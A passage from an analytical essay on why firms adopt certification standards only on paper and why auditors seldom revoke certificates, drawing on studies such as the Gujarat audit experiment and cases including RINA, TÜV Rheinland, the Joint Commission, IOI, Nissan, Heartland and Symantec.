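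Differences in implementation might explain some of the disagreement about what a certificate adds to an environmental management system. Yin and Schmeidler cite two studies in which firms with certified systems did better than firms with uncertified ones, and four, including one by King and colleagues, in which certification added little. Studies would find a smaller benefit from certification if more of the firms they sampled had adopted the standard only on paper. Yin and Schmeidler could not test this because their survey had no uncertified facilities.

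### Buyers who ask and buyers who check

Iatridis and Kesidou interviewed managers and owners at 45 small and medium-sized manufacturers in Attica, the region around Athens, after the 2008 financial crisis. All the firms were certified to ISO 14001, but about 65% had adopted it only on paper. The researchers counted a firm as a substantive adopter only if its manager answered every question positively and could produce evidence, such as records of corrective actions or minutes of management reviews. Sixteen firms passed. The others had an environmental policy and a list of objectives, but they either did not follow changes in the law closely or did not record what they had done to meet the objectives. They updated their documents at the last minute to get through the audit.

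Senior auditors from the certification bodies had encouraged the firms to take part, so some managers may have exaggerated how well they were doing. If so, more than 65% of the firms were symbolic adopters. But all the firms were small or medium-sized and in one region during a depression, so the percentage would probably be different elsewhere.

The number of ISO 14001 certificates in Greece rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013, while the economy was collapsing. Most of the interviewees wanted the certificate because it let them compete for public contracts, which many saw as their main or only chance of survival. For these firms L was about as large as it can be, since losing the certificate could have meant closing. But they also said that the government could not afford to monitor how firms applied the standard, and 32 interviewees thought most of the officials dealing with it didn't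 understand it. In 28 accounts, which overlap with these, interviewees described pressure from business customers or competitors to get certified, and they treated certification as box-ticking.

The Greek government was acting as a gatekeeper, meaning a buyer, regulator or platform that shuts out firms without a certificate. A gatekeeper that asks only to see the certificate raises L but doesn't change p or r. If p × r is close to zero, a firm will take great care to pass the audit but won't change its daily work, even if losing the certificate would bankrupt it.

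Of the 16 substantive adopters, eight wanted to sell abroad. Their foreign customers distrusted Greek companies because of the crisis and wanted tangible evidence of performance. One manager said that foreign partners assessed the firm constantly. The other eight used the standard to cut costs, such as by recycling and saving energy. For them C was small or negative, so they would have followed the standard without any threat. Only two of the ten interviewees who gave efficiency or profit as a motive did not adopt the standard substantively.

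Firms that export may also be better run in general, which could explain part of the difference. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, test more directly whether customers matter. They note that a certifiable standard can govern firms' conduct only if certified firms comply with it, and they study how far ISO-certified firms in China did so. Because all the firms were certified, differences between firms that seek certification and those that don't can't explain the results.

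Christmann and Taylor found that the firms chose their level of compliance strategically, according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from them. Managers could therefore comply partially, doing only as much as their customers would notice and care about.

Each of these three influences fits the formula. Customers' preferences help determine L, because if a customer only needs a certificate to keep on file, the firm loses nothing by neglecting the practice behind it. Monitoring by customers works like p and expected sanctions work like r × L, except that the customer, rather than the certifier, detects and punishes neglect.

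Suppose the valve maker's largest customer sends its own engineer to the plant without warning. The engineer has a 0.4 chance of finding the drifting gauges, and if that happens, there is a 0.7 chance that the customer will cancel orders worth $8m in profit. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.7 × $8m, or $2.24m a year. Calibration costs less, at $2m, so the firm will calibrate its gauges even if its certifier never revokes a certificate.

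This complicates the case for relying on revocation. A customer that inspects its suppliers already knows how they behave, so it learns little from the certifier. The customers who most need the certificate are too small or too far away to inspect suppliers, and they are also the least able to push a supplier beyond paperwork. The certifier's own p and r matter most for these customers. Revocation could help by giving them information they would otherwise lack, if they hear about it and care.

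Customers that monitor closely may also pick suppliers that already comply, which could explain Christmann and Taylor's finding even if monitoring has no effect on compliance. But the finding fits the Greek interviews, in which firms put the standard into practice when their buyers wanted evidence of performance, and mostly did not when their buyers asked only for a certificate.

### When regulators are watching

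Regulators can have the same effect as demanding customers. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that promised to regulate themselves then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching both them and their competitors. The effect of watching competitors fits Chester Bowles's view that most firms will obey a rule as long as they believe others can't get away with cheating.

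They also found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is compatible with the Chinese result, in which firms complied more when they expected sanctions, because the two threats work at different times. The Chinese firms already had certificates and feared what customers would do if they neglected the standard. A firm that makes a promise under threat from a regulator may mainly want the regulator to leave it alone, and it gets that as soon as it signs.

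Short and Toffel explain the result by arguing that some enforcement tools encourage a firm's own sense of obligation and others undermine it. Selection may also contribute, because regulators mostly threaten firms already in trouble, and Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Either explanation fits the Mexican plants that sought ISO 14001 after a fine and that regulators kept fining as often as uncertified plants.

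If a government forced the worst firms in an industry to get certified, it would bring in the firms least likely to go beyond paperwork, when they have the most reason to adopt the standard only for show. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional deterrence.

### Quiet certificates and slow starts

Some firms get certified and then say little about it. Carlos and Lewis (2015), in *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence*, followed corporations that had obtained a prominent environmental certification and found that they were less likely to publicise it when their recent actions contradicted it, especially if outsiders could easily see and understand the contradiction. Carlos and Lewis think these firms kept quiet for fear of looking like hypocrites.

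If customers don't know about a certificate, they won't notice its loss. The firms with the most embarrassing records may therefore have the least to lose from revocation. Carlos and Lewis present silence about a certificate as the reverse of symbolic adoption, since the firm has done the work and doesn't take the credit. This may be generous to some firms, because a certificate doesn't prove that a firm follows the standard, and conduct that plainly contradicts the standard is a reason to doubt that the firm follows it.

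Others defend symbolic adoption as a first step. *The Dynamic of Corporate Self-Regulation* (2024) argues that adopting ISO 14001 can put a firm on a new path, where its environmental and economic goals become intertwined. For example, once the valve maker has a written rule that somebody must calibrate the gauges every month, the technician can point to it when asking for money, even if the managers wrote it only for the auditors. One Greek manager, whose firm Iatridis and Kesidou classed as a substantive adopter, said that the standard required big changes that could not happen overnight. A researcher who had visited that firm a year or two earlier might have classed it as symbolic.

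Yin and Schmeidler's survey gives this defence little support. If facilities that adopted a standard on paper usually came to follow it in practice, those certified for longer should have built it further into their daily work. The correlation between time since certification and use in daily work was 0.01, even though two biases should have raised it. Some half-hearted early adopters had probably given up their certificates before the survey, and early adopters were probably keener to begin with. Following the same facilities for several years would be a better test, because the survey compared different facilities at one time.

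The survey gives more support to the idea that certificates get firms started. About 60% of the facilities either had an environmental management system that was less than a year old when they were certified or built one for the purpose. These facilities had integrated the standard slightly less than the others, but they gave certification more of the credit for their improvements. Certifiers therefore have some reason to be patient with a new client, but much less with one that still puts its records together at the last minute in its third cycle.

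### What separates practice from paperwork

The evidence suggests that firms are more likely to follow a standard in daily work under these conditions:

- Their customers care about the practice behind the certificate, monitor it and would punish neglect, as Christmann and Taylor found in China.
- They sell to buyers who distrust them and want proof of performance, like the eight exporters in Iatridis and Kesidou's interviews.
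- Following the standard saves them money, which was the motive of the other eight substantive adopters in Greece.
- Regulators watch them and their competitors closely, according to Short and Toffel.
- They made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions and had a reasonable compliance record beforehand, also according to Short and Toffel.
- Employees and production managers apply the standard themselves, as they did in Boiral's "mobilized" and "proactive" firms.
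- They set clear performance goals and track them, which went with greater reported improvement in Yin and Schmeidler's survey.
- They keep spending time and money on the system after certification, as the better performers in Aravind and Christmann's comparison did, although this may be a sign of commitment more than a cause of it.

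## Why do auditors seldom take certificates away?

Firms that follow a standard only on paper depend on lenient auditors, and auditors have reasons to be lenient. Suppose the valve maker's certification body makes a profit of $5,000 a year from auditing it and expects to keep it as a client for eight years. If the certifier revokes the certificate, it loses $40,000, and it might spend another $20,000 on staff time and lawyers if the firm appeals or sues. If it leaves the certificate in place, there might be one chance in 200 that a valve bursts, somebody discovers the uncalibrated gauges, and the newspapers ask who passed the audit. Revoking is then cheaper only if the scandal would cost the certifier more than $12m.

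The figures are invented, and no certifier does this calculation for each client. But a certifier that revokes a certificate is nearly certain to lose money soon, while any loss from overlooking a fault is unlikely and would come later. Most of the harm from a burst valve would also fall on people who never paid the certifier. And a certifier known for strictness could lose other clients, since a firm worried about its next audit can move to a rival as long as its certificate is still in force.

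Revocations may also be rare because most firms correct problems in time once auditors find them, as the nursing homes did in 21 of the 26 cases GAO examined. Counting revocations can't show which explanation is right. That requires going back to the same plants and checking whether the auditors' reports were true.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of pollution audits done with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two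 years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row.

But the plants chose their auditors and paid them. Plants and auditors both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the work. The board thought the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

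In 2009 the researchers began a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
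- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported most plants as just below the limit, where a plant appears legal but not suspiciously clean.

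| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year). They reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

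About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

This fits how the board punished plants. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over. Honest auditors raised p in the formula for every plant, but r × L was large only for the worst polluters, so only they had a good reason to clean up.

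This is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of certified and uncertified firms, because the lottery makes selection an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two groups. It is also the best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the conduct of the firms it audits. The size of the effect is less certain. A few plants had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations.

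The researchers also changed several things at once and can't say how much each one mattered. Paying auditors for accuracy may have had its own effect, because the pollution they reported jumped as soon as the bonuses began. But the changes probably depend on each other. For instance, if a plant can still choose its auditor, random checks do little to stop auditors from competing on leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

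Under the old system, auditors could already lose their own certification for filing false reports. The threat did little good, presumably because nobody repeated their measurements to check them.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ISO 9001. The Gujarat auditors only reported what they found, and the board decided on the penalty. A certification body does both jobs, so it probably has at least as much reason to overlook problems. The remedy would be harder to copy, though, because engineers can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but whether a management system works is partly a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree. A second audit would still catch a certifier that had skipped the visit or missed four hundred uncalibrated gauges. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

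### Rivals, repeat visits and who pays

In most markets, competition gives customers better service, and a driver who takes an old car for an emissions test may think the best service is a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages that test vehicles for American state governments. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed.

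Garages with many rivals could be in places where people drive newer, cleaner cars, which would raise their pass rates without any leniency. But that wouldn't explain why customers left after a failure, which is what a lenient garage would be trying to prevent. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when garages can't compete freely on price, since leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers.

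Certification bodies can compete on price, and firms do switch between them, even though switching takes some trouble. Of the 168 clients leaving the Polish certifier that Simon and Kafel studied, 38 were moving to a competitor, although nobody knows how many wanted a softer audit. A government that accredited more certifiers to make audits cheaper might also make them more lenient.

Many brands pay for a different kind of audit, to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, asked which auditors find more violations. According to a summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), they analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when:

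- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- the team had been to the same supplier before;
- its members had less experience or training;
- all its members were men.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post about an earlier version of the study, interprets the results as support for rotating auditors and for not letting firms pay their own. The researchers also found that auditors with more training in auditing reported significantly more violations, but those with more education did not.

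These auditors were not randomly assigned, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between factories. A factory on its second visit from the same team may have fixed what the team found the first time, and a supplier willing to pay for its own audit may have less to hide. The Gujarat experiment supports the finding on payment, which therefore deserves more weight than it would alone. The finding on training suggests that some missed failings are honest mistakes, which better incentives would do less to prevent.

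### What failures cost three certifiers

In the invented example, the certifier would revoke a certificate only if it feared a $12m scandal. Three real cases give some idea of what certifiers actually have to fear.

The Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, on 20 August 2012, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, which owns the standard used, SA8000. The standard covers working conditions, including safety. The factory burned on 11 September, killing more than 250 workers, as Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. RINA says the factory complied when RINA's auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that pictures taken afterwards show very different conditions. If that is right, a factory can go from compliant to deadly in two months, and a buyer can learn very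 little from a certificate that lasts for years.

In September 2018, survivors and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits. In September 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison, while the factory's owners went free, according to the campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Arson would explain how the fire started but not why so many people couldn't get out. The campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a computer simulation in which irregularities at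 the factory kept workers from escaping in time.

In the second case, the certified company set out to deceive its certifier. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that used cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never inspected the implants or the company's business records.

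One of the women sued the certifier in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. In 2017 the judges held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland owed the women compensation, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found it negligent. Of the three certifiers, TÜV Rheinland has had the most to fear from the courts, but that ruling came more than a decade after the discovery.

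TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites displayed to show that they protected their visitors' privacy. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged it with deceiving consumers. The FTC said TRUSTe had claimed to recheck every seal holder annually. According to a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2014), the FTC counted more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013 in which TRUSTe had skipped the recheck. In those cases, there was no annual review that could have caught a client misusing people's data and led to the loss of its seal.

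TRUSTe settled with the FTC for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recheck, and agreed not to misrepresent its practices. It must also report to the FTC every year on how it rechecks companies under the children's privacy law, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014). The FTC could act because TRUSTe had made a false promise to the public. If TRUSTe had promised only to recheck companies "periodically", the FTC would have found the same neglect much harder to punish.

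### Hospitals that keep their accreditation

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit organisation, accredits nearly 80% of American hospitals. Its approval counts as evidence that a hospital meets the requirements for payment by Medicare, so a hospital has a great deal to lose if that approval is withdrawn. State and federal inspectors also visit some of the same hospitals, so it is possible to see how the Commission responds to failings they find.

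*The Wall Street Journal* analysed hundreds of inspection reports from 2014 to 2016 and found that about 350 accredited hospitals violated Medicare requirements in 2014. More than a third of them had further violations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient safety issues rarely spur Joint Commission to withdraw seal of approval*. About 1% of the hospitals that were out of compliance that year lost their accreditation. Cooley Dickinson Hospital in Massachusetts stayed fully accredited. The federal government had threatened to cut off the hospital's Medicare funding after a pregnant woman died there without treatment for high blood pressure, as Healthcare Dive reported.

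The Journal similarly found that more than 100 psychiatric hospitals stayed fully accredited despite serious safety violations, and the Commission revoked or denied full accreditation for fewer than 1% of the psychiatric hospitals it oversaw in fiscal 2014 and 2015, according to KFF Health News' *Despite Safety Violations Linked To Deaths, Psychiatric Hospitals Remain Fully Accredited*.

If every hospital out of compliance counts as a finding, r was about 0.01 for the 350 hospitals, compared with 0.12 for the nursing homes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GAO counted only problems serious enough to end certification, and the Journal's figure probably includes lesser ones. Some hospitals may also have fixed their problems before the Commission had to decide. But more than a third of the hospitals had repeated violations, which suggests that many of the repairs didn't last.

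The Commission may hold back for the same reason the London jurors did, since few people want to close the only hospital in town. It also has unusually close ties to the hospitals. Twenty of its 32 board members were executives at health systems it accredits or at their parent organisations, according to *WSJ Casts Doubt on Value of TJC Accreditation*.

It is harder to say whether patients suffer from this. Lam and colleagues (2018, *BMJ*) compared accredited hospitals with hospitals reviewed by state inspectors instead, and concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Death rates after surgery were practically the same.

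The Joint Commission objected that the groups were too different to compare, since 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds while 66% of those it accredited had more, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission responds to study*. That is a fair criticism. But the Commission also argued from the same data that accredited hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions, as ACS Bulletin's *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) recounts. The differences between the groups also prevent this comparison from showing that accreditation saves 12,000 lives.

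The study compared privately inspected hospitals with publicly inspected ones, so it couldn't show what would happen to hospitals without either kind of inspection. It does suggest that patients gain little when a hospital chooses private inspection over public.

### Who disciplines the certifier

A certifier's own accreditation is the main thing it can lose. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, lists the organisations it has penalised each quarter in *Sanctions*. From January 2020 to June 2026, it imposed 183 full suspensions and 92 full withdrawals, mostly on laboratories and inspection bodies. Only eight of the suspensions and nine of the withdrawals were imposed on certification bodies, or between one and two of each a year. These counts exclude partial sanctions, which cover one location or one type of work.

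UKAS penalises only a few of the organisations it accredits. In the year to March 2025 it imposed 25 suspensions and 23 withdrawals. UKAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of 2,558 accredited customers, so each penalty affected about 1% of them. Some organisations will be in both counts, because withdrawal usually follows a suspension that didn't solve the problem.

American figures are even lower. ANAB, a US accreditation body, lists 78 withdrawals of accreditation from management-system certifiers from January 2020 to July 2026. Of these, 72 were voluntary, many of them because another company had bought the certifier. Three resulted from the end of a programme, one from the rules of a scheme, and one from ANAB's decision to leave Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. Only one entry, for a certifier called Graybie in 2023, mentions nonconformity, and it also mentions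 money.

As with the counts of lost certificates, the word "voluntary" can mislead here, because a certifier that expects a penalty can resign first. ANAB's separate list of suspensions includes two certifiers that asked to be suspended and then gave up their accreditation. Outsiders can't tell whether they were short of clients or expected a penalty.

Even a penalty that an accreditor imposes may have nothing to do with bad audits. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products and management systems, was still suspended when the accreditor UKAS updated *Organisations under sanction* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The Board says the suspension essentially concerns a change in its corporate structure. Confidentiality agreements prevent UKAS from publicly giving its reasons.

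The penalties are also milder than they sound. When UKAS suspends or withdraws a certifier's accreditation, the certifier's existing certificates normally stay valid unless they were issued incorrectly. The valve maker might not notice until its next yearly audit was due. In July 2023 Ireland's accreditation body suspended NSAI, the national standards authority, from some of its certification work after finding nonconformities in an audit. NSAI could still carry out ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 audits during the suspension if it met certain conditions, according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas, 2023).

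Accreditation bodies have a weaker version of the certifier's conflict of interest. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, charges fees to the organisations it accredits, and its turnover was £48m in 2024–25. But it is the only such body in Britain, so a British certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient one. UKAS's European counterparts evaluate it every four years, most recently in November 2024. That evaluation also covered the reforms UKAS had begun after investigating its own role in the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. UKAS kept its place in the European agreement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work.

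## Where has losing a certificate had serious consequences?

The average firm that loses a certificate suffers too little harm for researchers to detect. But a few well-known firms have lost customers, money or a whole line of business after an outside body withdrew its approval. They include a palm oil company, a carmaker, a card payment processor and two sellers of web security certificates. The carmaker lost a management-system certificate, while the others lost their standing in schemes run by their own industries, where buyers or the scheme's owner could do more damage than an ISO certifier can.

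### IOI and palm oil

IOI Group, a Malaysian company, grows oil palms and refines the oil into fats for food makers. In 2004 it helped found the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which certifies plantations and refineries that meet its rules on forests, peatland and compliance with national law. By 2016 some large Western food and sweet makers would buy only certified oil, according to a Reuters report in The Sun (Malaysia), *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create* (2016).

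In April 2015 Aidenvironment, a campaign group based in Amsterdam, complained about three IOI subsidiaries in Indonesia. RSPO's complaints panel upheld part of the complaint the following March. In its decision letter, RSPO (2016), the panel found that two subsidiaries had cleared land without environmental permits and that IOI had cleared more land than the local authorities allowed. The third subsidiary had cleared 141 hectares of peatland, although IOI knew that RSPO's rules and Indonesian law prohibited this.

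RSPO's board, rather than a certification body, suspended the entire IOI group's certification from 1 April 2016, although the estates that drew complaints produced only about 2% of the group's crude palm oil (The Edge Malaysia, 2016).

Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and Kellogg all stopped buying from IOI. *IOI Group* (2016), a case study by the business-risk tracking company RepRisk, also lists Colgate-Palmolive, Hershey's, Johnson & Johnson and Procter & Gamble. According to The Edge Malaysia (2016), IOI told analysts that about 7.5% of its yearly operating earnings were at risk, and it had enough certified oil in stock for four to six weeks.

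Estimates of the fall in IOI's share price depend on the dates chosen. RepRisk put it at about 7% and Reuters at 11%. The Edge Malaysia measured from the year's high of RM5 to a low of RM4.12 and got 17.6%. IOI was worth about RM27bn at the end of June, so these falls amount to very roughly RM2bn to RM5.5bn. None of the estimates adjusts for market-wide movements, as a proper event study would, or shows how much of the fall was a reaction to the land clearing itself.

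The damage to profits came late. IOI Corporation's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) attributes a 5% drop in volume at the Rotterdam refinery to the suspension, but the specialty fats business, which sold to the big food companies, still made more profit in the year to June 2016 than the year before. Its profit fell the following year, although RSPO had reinstated IOI five weeks into that year. IOI Corporation's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) describes the fall as "fully attributable" to business lost through the suspension and the campaigns that followed. Campaign groups kept pressing customers not to return, and many of the customers bought on long forward contracts, so the effect of losing a contract lasted for months.

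By the end of that year, IOI had won back most of the customers. The group's pre-tax profit had risen 13%, mainly because palm oil prices were high. In September 2017 IOI agreed to sell 70% of the fats business to Bunge, an American food company, in a deal that valued the whole business at €425m plus $850m. IOI did not give the suspension as a reason for the sale, and the valuation shows that the business had survived it.

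IOI first responded by suing. In IOI Corporation's *IOI Challenges RSPO Board's Suspension Decision in Swiss Court* (2016), published on 9 May, its chief executive argued that a breach on the plantations should not affect refineries certified under different rules, or contracts signed before the suspension. These complaints about proportion were reasonable, given the 2%. But customers and activists criticised the lawsuit heavily, and on 6 June IOI announced that it was dropping the case. In *IOI Withdraws Legal Challenge Against RSPO Board's Decision* (2016), IOI also promised to adopt RSPO Next, a stricter certification, from the end of the year.

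IOI also created a sustainability committee chaired by its chief executive, hired a head of sustainability, drew up a plan to restore the damaged peatland and extended its policy to outside suppliers. RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, a little over four months after it began. According to RSPO's *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016), independent experts would inspect the work on site and return after twelve months, and the panel would recommend a new suspension if they found significant failures. These checks made it harder for IOI to fall out of compliance again, as several of the nursing homes GAO studied had.

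RSPO had suspended IOI before, freezing the group's certification process from April 2011 to February 2013 over a complaint about estates in Sarawak, according to a market report carried by MPOB, Malaysia's palm oil board. The second suspension may not show that the first failed as a deterrent, because two of the three Indonesian subsidiaries had developed their land in 2009, before it began.

### Nissan and its inspectors

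In Japan, Nissan carries out the final inspection of each new car on behalf of the transport ministry. The ministry requires certified inspectors to sign off cars for the Japanese market but not cars for export (The Star, *Nissan resumes some production amid scandal, fresh wrongdoing found*, 2017). Nissan's Japanese plants also held ISO 9001 certificates.

On 18 September 2017 ministry officials visited a Nissan plant and found trainees doing the final checks. Nissan told its plants to stop, but several carried on. Reuters' *Nissan Pauses Car Production in Japan After Major Recall* (2017) reported that on 19 October Nissan halted production for the Japanese market at all six plants. It also recalled about 1.2 million cars. The plants' certifier, the Japan Gas Appliances Inspection Association, then made its own visits and revoked their ISO 9001 certificates for domestic production on 31 October.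 Xinhua's *Japan's Nissan loses ISO certificates for domestic production* (2017) reported that the plants kept their certificates for export production.

The certifier acted within six weeks of the ministry's visit, but it had missed the problem for decades. An investigation by an outside law firm, summarised in Nissan (2017), found that trainees were routinely doing final inspections at many plants by the 1990s, and perhaps at one plant since 1979. They marked the forms with stamps borrowed from qualified inspectors. When the ministry, Nissan's headquarters or the ISO auditors came, foremen moved the trainees to other jobs or gave them inspectors' badges. Some trainees who sat the qualifying exam received the answers with the questions.

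Nissan had cut staff at a uniform rate across each plant without checking that enough inspectors remained. Foremen knew what was happening, but the quality managers above them did not. Employees knew about the whistleblowing system but thought it would change nothing. The threat of losing a certificate can't influence managers who don't know about the problems that put it at risk, and the foremen, who did know, had an incentive to meet production targets.

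Nissan's passenger car sales in Japan fell more than 55% in October 2017 after the scandal, according to AFP's *Nissan slashes profit forecasts after inspection scandal* (2018). Nissan (2018) put the cost of the disruption and extra sales expenses at ¥39.6bn in the last quarter of 2017. It also cut its forecast of yearly operating profit from ¥645bn to ¥565bn, partly for other reasons such as weak prices in the United States. Xinhua reported an expected recall cost of about ¥25bn.

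Losing ISO 9001 seems to have caused hardly any of this. The production halt and the recall concerned the ministry's rules, and both began before the revocation. Nissan's shares fell by up to 2.4% on 20 October, eleven days before the certifier acted (BloombergQuint, 2017). Production for Japan resumed on 7 November, a week after the certifier revoked the certificates and a week before the press reported the revocation. Nissan could therefore make and sell cars in Japan without the certificates. Its sales there rose 4.8% in the year to March 2018, helped by new models (Nissan, 2018).

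After the scandal, Nissan put the final inspection line behind a security gate that opened only for qualified inspectors and gave them red caps so anyone else would stand out. It destroyed the spare stamps, slowed the production line and planned to train 107 more inspectors by March 2018. It also hired an outside firm to audit the line every week and promised unannounced internal audits, which would make it harder for foremen to hide trainees. Nissan had to report its progress to the ministry every three months.

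These changes didn't solve everything. In July 2018 Nissan admitted that its Japanese plants had falsified emissions and fuel economy tests (Meyer, 2018, *Nissan Shares Tank as It Admits That Some of Its Factories Faked*, Fortune). The discovery counts partly in the reforms' favour, because it came from a company-wide audit prompted by the inspection scandal. Another recall that December is less encouraging. It covered more than 140,000 cars from the 2017 and 2018 model years because their final inspections might have been wrong (MLIT, 2018, *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan*).

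### Heartland and the card networks

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. Visa and other card networks require processors to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and Visa publishes a list of processors that have passed an outside assessment. Banks and merchants use the list to decide which processors to trust with card data. Heartland passed its assessment in 2008.

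In January 2009 Heartland announced that hackers had broken into its systems. American prosecutors later charged a group with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several retailers. Visa removed Heartland from its list in March 2009, along with RBS WorldPay, another processor that hackers had attacked. Heartland passed a new assessment and was back on the list by early May, about seven weeks later.

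During those weeks, Visa put Heartland on probation and monitored it more closely, but let it continue to process Visa payments. Merchants that used Heartland had little reason to leave quickly, and little time to do so before Heartland returned to the list.

The breach cost Heartland about $140m, mostly in settlements and legal costs, including a settlement of up to $60m for banks that had issued Visa cards. The company would have faced those claims even if Visa had not removed it from its list. Its shares had already lost more than half their value before Visa acted. As with Nissan, the misconduct or accident caused the harm, and the loss of certified status came afterwards.

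Heartland then developed a system that encrypts card data from the moment a customer swipes the card, which went further than the standard required. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, campaigned for other processors to do the same. The cost of the breach is enough to explain both decisions. In 2016 a competitor, Global Payments, bought Heartland for about $4.3bn.

Visa's executives said at the time that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant when the breach happened. If a breach voids an assessor's approval, a processor has to avoid breaches as well as pass assessments to stay on the list. But losing the listing for seven weeks adds little to the incentive to avoid a breach, because a breach is already ruinously expensive.

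### Symantec, Entrust and the browsers

Websites use digital certificates to prove to a visitor's browser that they are what they claim to be. Anyone who obtained a false certificate for a bank's website could impersonate the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browser makers such as Google, Mozilla and Apple keep lists of the authorities they trust. Outside auditors check the authorities every year, but the browser makers decide which ones stay on their lists. If a browser stops trusting an authority, visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page security warning, so the authority's certificates are no longer worth buying.

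Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's web addresses without permission. Google responded with a milder penalty, requiring Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016. In March 2017, Google engineers wrote that an inquiry into further problems had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called the accusation exaggerated and said that only the 127 had been issued improperly.

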